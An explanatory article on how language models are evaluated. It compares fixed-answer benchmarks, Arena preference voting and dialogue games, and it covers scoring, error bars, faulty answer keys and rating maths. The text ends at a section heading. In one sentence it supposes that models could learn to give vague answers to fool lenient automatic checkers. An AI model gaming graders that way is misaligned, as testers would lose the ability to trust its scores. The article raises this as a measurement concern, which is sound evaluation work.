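# Reference-Based, Preference-Based and Interaction-Based Evaluation of Language Models

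## Three ways to score a language model

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and writes more text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A person or another program sends the model text, called a prompt, and each message from either side is called a turn. Evaluating a language model means measuring how well it does something. Developers do this to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, and buyers and governments do it to decide which models to use and for what.

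The usual instrument is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and explains the parts using GSM8K, a well-known set of mathematics questions. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They chose school word problems as the task and score them by exact match, so an answer counts only if it equals the stored one. Nobody observes the reasoning ability itself, so the score serves as a proxy for it, which may be good or poor.

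Reference-based evaluation, such as GSM8K, scores a model's output against an answer or test fixed in advance. Preference-based evaluation ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, usually to their own questions. Interaction-based evaluation scores a model by what it achieves under set rules over several turns with a partner, an opponent or an environment.

### One need, tested three ways

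Suppose a patient reads the word *edema* (swelling from fluid trapped in the body's tissues) in a hospital letter and wants a language model to explain it. How good is a given model at that sort of help?

A reference-based test would turn the need into an item such as "What does *edema* mean?", with four possible answers, one of them right. A program gives the item to each model and checks the letter it picks against the answer key. The score is the share of right answers across this item and a few hundred others on medical terms. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, works like this. The method is inexpensive and leaves no room for dispute about the marking. It tests whether the model knows the word, but not whether it could explain the word to the patient, because the model only has to pick a letter.

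In a preference-based test, the patient writes her own prompt. On Arena, the largest public voting site for models (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), she might type, "My letter says I have edema in both ankles, should I worry?" *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the procedure. The site sends her prompt to two anonymous models and shows their answers side by side. She votes for the better one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until she can choose. She learns the models' names only after voting. Each comparison is called a battle, and a statistical method uses many battles to calculate a strength score for each model, called its Bradley–Terry rating. Her vote can reflect tone, clarity and anything else she values in an explanation. But she asked because she did not know what edema was, so she could well vote for a fluent wrong answer.

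An interaction-based test might use the party game Taboo. One model, the describer, receives the word *edema* and a list of forbidden words, perhaps *swelling*, *fluid* and *puffy*. It must get a second model, the guesser, to name the term without using any forbidden word in its clues. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a real game in which Llama-3.1-405B played both roles and the target word was "ugly". A program called the game master gave the describer the rules, including that every message must start with "CLUE:". The describer's clue was about something unpleasing to the eye that often makes a bad impression. The game master passed the clue on, and the guesser replied "Eyesore". The game master then told the describer that the guess was wrong and asked for another clue. One complete play is called an episode, and a game in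 which models fill every role is called self-play.

Games also reveal failures that an answer key can't capture. *GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game much like Taboo, in which one model asks questions to guess a word and the other must answer without saying it. When the answering model could first give a short description, the ChatGPT of that time said the word in 23% of trials, compared with under 1% for GPT-4. However, the guesser is also a language model, so a clue that works on it may not help a worried patient.

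### Three questions for sorting tests

The three methods differ in who supplies the task, who or what decides success, and whether later turns depend on the model's earlier responses. Chiang and colleagues had already sorted benchmarks by versions of the first two differences, namely whether the questions come from a static set or a live source and whether ground truth (a known right answer) or human preference determines the score.

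*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a test interactive only if what the model does changes what it meets next. A test with several turns is still static if all the prompts were written beforehand, because the model gets the same second prompt whatever it did with the first. A short task can be interactive if the model uses a tool and the result changes what it meets next.

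For the multiple-choice item, the test-maker supplies the task, the answer key determines the score, and there are no later turns. In Taboo, the test-maker supplies the word and the rules, the program applies the rules, and almost every turn depends on the one before. In Arena, the user supplies the task and picks the winner. Users can also respond to the models' answers with follow-up questions, which makes Arena partly interactive, but most stop early. The conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns.

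Many tests fall between the approaches, and coding tests are the most common example. A benchmark such as HumanEval gives the model a programming problem, and then a program runs the submitted code on prepared test cases. Many different programs could pass, but this is still reference-based evaluation because the test cases are fixed in advance, and Chiang and colleagues classify it as ground truth. A coding test becomes interactive when the model can see what went wrong and try again, not merely because its code is run for scoring. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, gives the example of Asuka-Bench, which has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets the model revise its work after feedback from a browser.

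LLM judges are language models that grade or compare answers in place of a person. Using one changes who decides but leaves the rest of the evaluation the same. MT-Bench, for example, uses fixed questions and has GPT-4 pick the better of two answers. Qiao and colleagues count this as preference-based, but it is safer to call it an imitation of preference-based evaluation, because no person has expressed a preference. When a judge checks an answer against a stored solution, the evaluation is reference-based. A score "by LLM judge" could therefore belong to any of the three approaches, and a reader has to find out what the judge was told to look for.

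Some tests replace the human user with a simulated one. In τ-bench and AgentClinic, two of the examples that Xuan and colleagues give, a language model plays a customer or a patient. Its replies depend on what the tested model has just said, so these tests are interactive. They are much like Arena conversations, except that the test-maker sets the goal and there is no person to like or dislike the answers.

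Even game-based evaluation is not fully separate from answer keys. Schlangen and colleagues call it "reference-free", and *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that success means reaching a goal state under formal rules, with no comparison to a stored answer. That is a little too strong for Taboo, where the program compares the guess with a stored word. But nobody has to write an ideal clue, because the describer, unlike a model answering an item with a key, can reach the goal in any way the rules allow.

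Such mixtures are now normal. Wang had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark, and compared the first eight months of 2024 with the same months of 2026. The share of papers with an interactive test rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, yet about 95% used a fixed collection of tasks or starting positions in both years. Of the 1,615 papers with an interactive test in 2026, 1,441 also had a fixed collection. Ways of deciding success moved too, and a paper could use more than one:

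| What decides success | Share of papers, January–August 2024 | Share of papers, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer or formula | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Running code or checking an environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| LLM judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Human judge | 9.8% | 4.7% |

Wang checked by hand that a sample of the papers belonged in the collection, but did not check the model's labels for their designs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The increases in the table would still hold if up to 5% of the labels were wrong. The low figure for human judges counts published designs regardless of how much they are used, so a voting site with millions of users counts the same as a benchmark that was never run again.

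### Terms for judging a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. It depends on the claim being made: a high score on the edema items is decent evidence that a model knows medical vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that it can explain a diagnosis. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

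Replicability means that repeating the test on the same model gives the same result, or nearly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same test can give slightly different scores from one run to the next. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards institute NIST describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

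Task realism, which researchers often call ecological validity, is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people use a model. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines a related concept, external validity, as whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. A realistic task helps with this but does not guarantee it, because a model's performance on one patient's question about edema may not predict its performance on the next patient's.

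Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how far two rankings put the same models in the same order. One common version, Kendall's tau, goes through every pair of models and checks whether both rankings agree on which is better. With *n* models, *C* pairs in agreement and *D* pairs in disagreement, and no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

If two tests rank four models and disagree about only one of the six pairs, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Complete agreement gives 1 and exactly reversed rankings give -1. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, used this measure on eight models, which make 28 pairs. With so few pairs, swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking changes tau by about 0.07. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how large the gaps between models are or whether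 either test is valid.

### Where the three-way division comes from

Qiao and colleagues wrote in August 2023 that existing methods were either reference-based or preference-based, and proposed conversational games as a new approach. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Potsdam, then named three paradigms, the newest being "game-agency-based evaluation". Schlangen and colleagues, from the same group, gave the fullest account of the division in July 2025. They argue that standard benchmarks are controlled but static, and that user votes are interactive but less controlled, so they propose dialogue games as tests that are both controlled and interactive. Interaction-based evaluation is broader than dialogue games and also includes simulated users and tool environments.

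Other researchers divide the field differently. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) lists automated benchmarks, human preference and, as an emerging third category, LLM judges. Momentè and colleagues, including Schlangen, compare question benchmarks, games and tests of single mental abilities such as working memory, but leave out voting. *Game Arena* (2026), from another team, compares static benchmarks, preference votes and games, as the Potsdam version does, and argues that games address both the saturation of benchmarks and the subjectivity of votes.

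Schlangen and colleagues compare their three paradigms on nine features:

| Feature | Reference-based | Preference-based | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | yes | no | yes |
| Replicability | yes | no | yes |
| Turns | one | one or more | one or more |
| Text/image parity | no | no | yes |
| Cost of testing a model | fixed | open | fixed |
| Danger of leakage | high | very low | low |
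| Cost of new instances | high | open | low |
| Cost of new tasks | high | no control | low |
| Danger of saturation | high | low | low |

In the table, text/image parity means that the same material can be presented as text or as an image. One Potsdam game, for example, shows models a grid either as rows of characters or as a picture. The cost of preference-based testing is "open" because vote collection has no natural stopping point, and ratings grow steadier the longer a model stays on the site. An instance is one specific version of a game, such as Taboo with the target word *edema*, whereas a new task would be a new game. Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. Saturation occurs when leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

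The table comes from Schlangen and colleagues, who build and maintain clembench, a public collection of dialogue games for testing language models. They say they compiled the properties "as claimed in the work cited", so the entries are claims. The choice of rows favours games, which have the best entry, or share it, in every row except leakage. There is no row for realism, where voting would clearly have won, since preference-based evaluation has higher ecological validity according to the paper's abstract.

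Individual entries are also open to challenge. Parity between text and image seems to reflect how clembench was programmed, since a fixed test could also present each question in both forms. In their prose, Schlangen and colleagues claim only "a certain degree" of replicability for games. The low danger of saturation is open to question because by August 2026 Hakimov and colleagues were reporting a score of 91.8 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 on clembench games in English.

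## The case for fixed reference answers

The main argument for fixed reference answers is that they give the tester control. To test whether models understand medical vocabulary, a tester can write items on it, give every model the same items and mark them all by the same rule, so a higher score can't be the result of easier questions. Anyone with the items can repeat the test and go through each wrong answer to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge, misread the question or gave a good answer that the key didn't allow.

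Fixed reference answers let outsiders check developers' claims. Epoch AI, a research group, reran the science benchmark GPQA on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Nobody could rerun a month of user votes this way, because the users and their questions would be different.

Testers can also put as much expert work into the questions as their budget allows. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (HLE), with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions at the limits of academic knowledge. According to the HLE results page of Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes and submitted over 70,000 questions. Several leading models of the time failed to answer about 13,000 of these correctly, and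 reviewers with graduate degrees chose the final set from those.

Because the tester chooses the questions, a score can also show where a model is strong. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, so the whole gap came from the knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. By mid-November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

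The best score on the full HLE was 54.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard in November 2026. Two older tests leave less room for improvement. Top models score about 91% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions, from its combined index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it.

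### How a program marks an answer

There are several ways to mark an answer automatically, and each misreads some answers.

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is, so a program can use these probabilities to find the model's answer to a multiple-choice item. For example, the program gives the model the question "What does *edema* mean?" with four options, and counts whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as its answer. In another version, the model sees only the question, and the program calculates how likely the model would be to write out each option. That version can favour a wrong answer in common wording over a right one in unusual wording. Neither version suits models that reason at length before they answer. Some companies also don't release the necessary probabilities. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* describes running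 into this problem when trying to test an OpenAI model this way.

The alternative is to let the model write a reply, usually after an instruction such as "end with 'Answer:' and the letter", and have a program search the reply for the letter. A model that writes "the third option" may then get no credit for a correct choice. More often, a model gets undeserved credit by ruling out the other options to reach an answer it could not have produced without seeing the options.

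Exact match doesn't require a list of answer options. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, ignoring differences such as capitalization and spacing. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of their scoring. It works well for a whole number or a name, but if the key defined *edema* as "swelling from trapped fluid", it would reject "fluid build-up in the tissues".

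In mathematics, a program can test whether two expressions are equal, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count as correct. This removes most false rejections, but someone still has to decide how much rounding to allow and which notations to recognise.

For code, the reference is a prepared set of test cases called unit tests. Too few tests can let faulty programs pass. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes how the UTBoost project added tests to SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests accepted. Unit tests can also reject correct code. Artificial Analysis had to change its set-up for the coding benchmark SciCode so that slow but correct programs would pass.

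Finally, a second language model can compare a free-form answer with the answer key. HLE uses OpenAI's o3-mini for this, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a similar "equality checker" for HLE-Diamond. This is easier than judging without a key, because the model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and graded it in several ways. They compared each set of grades with a rule-based check of the model's free-form answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

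| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option, with options hidden from the model | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |

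A very small model with the answer key graded better than a very large one without it. Ordinary multiple choice did badly mainly because its scores were too high. In 85% of the cases where it disagreed with the free-answer result, the model had picked the right option but got the free answer wrong. These figures come from one model on one subject, but the pattern was similar when people graded 800 free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions.

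### How precise a score is

The items in a test stand for all the items that the tester could have written, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test on which each answer is either right or wrong:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of items. For a model with 80% right on 1,000 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. On 30 items it is about 7.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5% for the long test and from about 66% to 94% for the short one.

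The formula fails on short tests with very high or low scores. A model with 29 of 30 answers right would get an interval that ends at 103%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods instead of such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include GPQA Diamond.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. In the reading test DROP, many questions share a passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of a real DROP score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

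Randomness in the model's answers also adds uncertainty, but repeating each question can reduce it. In Miller's example, the items range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each item twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats could reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the choice of items is also random.

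Most people want to know which of two models is better, and fixed items have a particular advantage here. Suppose that model A gets 80% on a test of 1,000 items and model B gets 83%. If all we know is the two averages, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.26² + 1.19²) ≈ 1.7 points.

The 95% interval for B's lead then runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the lead could be luck.

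But both models answered the same items, so we can compare them item by item. Suppose both were right on 760 items and both wrong on 130, while only B was right on 70 and only A on 40. On each item, B's score minus A's is 1, 0 or −1, and the average is 0.03. The variance of these differences is 110/1,000 − 0.03², or about 0.109, so the standard error is √(0.109/1,000), about 1.0 point. The interval now runs from about 1 to 5 points and excludes zero. It is narrower, without any added items, because the same items tend to be hard for both models and a paired comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

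Public leaderboards don't always use paired comparisons. Scale Labs ranks a model below another only if their separate confidence intervals don't overlap. On the November 2026 scores, five models with between 44.3% and 46.5% on HLE would therefore share second place. They all answered the same 2,500 questions, so a paired comparison might well separate some of them. Still, Scale Labs' method is better than usual practice. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

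### Wrong answer keys

More items make a score more precise, but they can't correct errors in the answer key. Several recent audits have found a substantial number of these errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports that the model's developers checked 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks and removed 3,634 of them, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% on a medical one. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

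HLE had more errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had specialists check all 2,500 questions with help from several language models. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions did not all have wrong keys. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide. After the revisions, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average across the whole test and 30 to 40 points higher on the items with a corrected question or key. The ratio between those gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the items needed such a correction.

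One of the wrong keys was for a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The key gave "less than 1", on the grounds that computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 1, which a grader using the key would have marked wrong.

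HLE's selection process probably made such errors more common. Its makers kept questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily because correct answers are marked wrong. The human reviewers then had to find the mistake in a question at the edge of their own knowledge.

Wrong answer keys matter less for rankings than for absolute scores, at least in this case. The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues report results ranked in the same order before and after the revision, except that it separated two that had tied. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and stayed first, and Grok 4.1 rose from 19.9% to 29.0% and stayed last. These results call for some caution because the team works for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison, and used models' answers to help find suspect items. Earlier work on MMLU found that errors can change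 rankings when they are concentrated in one subject. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* also cites an audit of database questions in which corrections changed the ranking of the tested methods.

Errors in the reference answers matter most near the top of the scale. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and a model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers.

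The fixed format makes it possible to find and repair these errors. The simplest way is to look for questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice questions of three statistics exams this way and found two wrong keys, both among the 25 questions from a high-school exam. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. An item that strong models miss and weak ones get right doesn't fit the estimates and is worth checking. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were faulty. Some of the errors were copied unchanged from older datasets. This could be a common problem, because 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused items from existing ones.

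HLE's makers update one version, HLE-Rolling, as people report mistakes, and HLE-Diamond is another cleaned version. But scores on different versions can't be compared directly, so testers have to rerun the older models or treat the revised test as a new one.

### Sensitivity to prompts and formats

The same model can get different scores on the same items if the tester changes the instructions or settings. Epoch AI found that its average over 16 runs differed from other published scores for the same model. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are). The amount of reasoning matters even more for recent models. On Artificial Analysis' combined index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

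Strict answer formats can also make a test of knowledge partly a test of following instructions. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data that programs can read. They recommend that testers measure format-following separately, allow retries and check that the answer-extraction program works for every model. Testers can then tell when a model has defined *edema* correctly but put the definition in the wrong field.

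Testers can check for sensitivity by rewording the items or relabelling the options and running the test again. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports a bug in its own software that would have invalidated this check. One program stored new labels for the multiple-choice options, but the code that wrote the prompts never read them. The models received the original prompts every time, so their scores would have looked perfectly stable.

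A fixed test can measure reliability as well as accuracy if its makers plan for it, for example by writing several variants of each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. In November 2026, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

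### Guessing and clues in the options

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on a test with four options per question. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options per question and 64% with ten. This is partly why MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU. Blind guessing is easy to correct for because it raises scores by a predictable amount.

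Clues in the options are a bigger problem. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo generated the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these were apparently easier to tell from the right ones. Without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. These results don't show how far an ordinary model relies on the clues when it can also read the question.

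Having models write their own answers removes the clues that multiple-choice options give. When Chandak and colleagues took the options away from GPQA Diamond and used a model to compare the answers with the key, scores fell by over 20% and the best model they tested got 60%. Several chat models also moved up the rankings, while some open-weight models (which anyone can download) moved down. A test that looks nearly saturated as multiple choice may therefore still separate models when they have to write the answer.

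Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense or have several good answers. Removing these questions cut the two datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. A model might also learn to give vague or multiple answers that a lenient checker accepts. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the checker. For new tests, it is probably better to have experts write questions with one short, definite answer from the start.

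### Whether the items represent the ability

Even with a correct key and a careful scoring program, a benchmark may lack construct validity. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts found that about 78% of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Of the test-makers, 12.3% relied solely on convenience sampling, taking items from whatever source was at hand, and another 27% used it in part. AIME, an American mathematics competition, illustrates the risk. Students sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score may not carry over to the same problems with large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models. The experts' percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

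An average can also hide large differences within a subject. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a model that scored 54% on MATH overall but from 27% to 74% on individual topics. To look for gaps in the tests, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts. Across ten benchmarks, a few concepts, such as English Premier League football, came up very often, while most came up rarely. About 1% were missing completely, including some legal concepts. This method can find topics that a test-maker forgot, but it can't determine which topics belong in a test. The team found that at most about a third of the main model's concepts were relevant to any one benchmark.

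The last objection is that many useful tasks have no single right answer. A summary, a translation or an explanation of a hospital letter can be good in many different ways, and comparing it with one stored answer would penalise good work for being different. "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges a limit of this kind, stating that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but wouldn't by itself show that a model could do research.

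One reply is to fix the criteria in advance and leave the answer open. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria written by experts. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every one. In October 2026 the best model passed 33% of the tasks. Criteria for the patient's question about edema might include a correct definition, plain wording and advice on when to call a doctor. A tester could apply them to any model's explanation and see which criteria it missed. But the experts have to decide beforehand what a good explanation contains, and this patient may have wanted to know something they didn't think of.

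## The case for human preference votes

Preference-based evaluation lets the person who asked the question judge the answers, so a patient worried about her ankles can vote for the one she prefers without an answer key or a list of criteria.

Chiang and colleagues started the voting site Arena in 2023 because they saw several weaknesses in fixed tests. Closed questions miss the flexible way people use chatbots, and fixed questions can leak into training data. For many complex tasks, they added, finding a definitive right answer is "not only challenging but sometimes unattainable". Arena's users bring new questions every day and decide for themselves what makes an answer good.

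Arena's users write their own prompts, so the topics depend on what they want to know. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts with a clustering program and found 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medicine. The largest topic made up only about 1% of the total. Models differed much more on some topics than on others. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 had a 97% win rate against Llama-2-70b-chat on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53% on prompts about films. A test made up of hard problems would not reveal that someone who just wants film recommendations would gain little from the stronger model.

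The founders later turned the project into a company, then called LMArena. In a statement of its aims, the company wrote that its ranking is "based on how people actually use AI". By its own count, about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare a model for the exact questions. It doesn't pay voters, and argues that people who vote out of interest in their own questions judge more carefully.

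Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than marking each one. Two people may give the same answer different marks, and Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw no way to make so many people follow one marking scheme. Comparisons may also be less affected by changing expectations, since a stricter voter would give both answers a lower mark but could still prefer the same one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to study how people's standards rise.

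### From prompt to vote

When the patient submits her question, Arena randomly draws two models to answer it, but some models are more likely to be drawn than others. LMArena explained that it shows new models more often to rate them quickly, and highly rated models more often because users want good answers. Some of the models are unreleased versions that developers test under code names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the patient's vote counts in the ranking only if she casts it before she sees the models' names. This stops her from voting based on a company's reputation.

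Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that the vote must then pass. Arena uses a language model to detect prompts meant to reveal which model is answering, such as "What is your name?", and discards the votes on them, which make up less than 4% of the total. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about another 10%.

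Another filter, added in September 2025, removes users whose votes look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had tried an early version that compared each user's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 bad users, whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the bad users and one ordinary user.

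Since May 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, so some votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare models. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, but Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it calculates the ratings.

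### From votes to ratings

Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each model has one rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that model A will beat model B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 15 points gives 52%, and a lead of 2 points gives 50.3%. The formula depends only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change these percentages.

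To find the ratings, a program starts with provisional values and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded vote. It then adjusts all the ratings together until the votes as a whole are as probable as possible. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. Ratings of 200, 100 and 0 fit both results exactly. They also predict that A would win 76% of battles against C, even if A and C have never been matched. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without matching every pair.

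The prediction could be wrong. If A and C did meet and A won only 60 of 100 battles, no set of three ratings could fit all the results, because a single number per model can't represent C doing unusually well against A. The fitted ratings would be a compromise. Chiang and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty with a method that remains valid when the formula fits the votes imperfectly.

A vote can take a value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each side. Ties are common. In the version of the ranking that Arena publishes without them, the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes. A 52% share on the main ranking is therefore best read as wins plus half the ties.

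Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after each game, so the order of games affects the result. Order matters for chess players because they improve or decline, but many Arena models are fixed versions. The Bradley–Terry model instead uses all the votes at once. Nobody can rerun the votes, but outsiders can check the calculation, because LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public and shows how to run it on published votes.

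### What the top of the ranking means

The text ranking grew from about 240,000 votes in January 2024 to 9,241,799 votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). In mid-November, Arena gave these figures for the top five models, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the ratings.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
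|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the widest interval because it was new and had the fewest votes. Its 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon could easily have been due to chance. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −7 to 15 points.

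The possible ranks show how far each model could move within the uncertainty. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena counts the models whose entire intervals lie above its own and adds one. For the worst, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of that model's interval and adds one. Arena calls two models tied if their possible ranks overlap. This rule is very cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both could rank third, even though their confidence intervals (1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513) don't overlap.

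More votes would determine the models' order but wouldn't make the differences between them larger. The model in 100th place had a rating of 1439, so by the formula it would still get 38% of the votes against the leader. By 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon had grown to 7 points, which means an expected 51% of votes, so price or speed would be a better basis for choosing between them.

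### Style control

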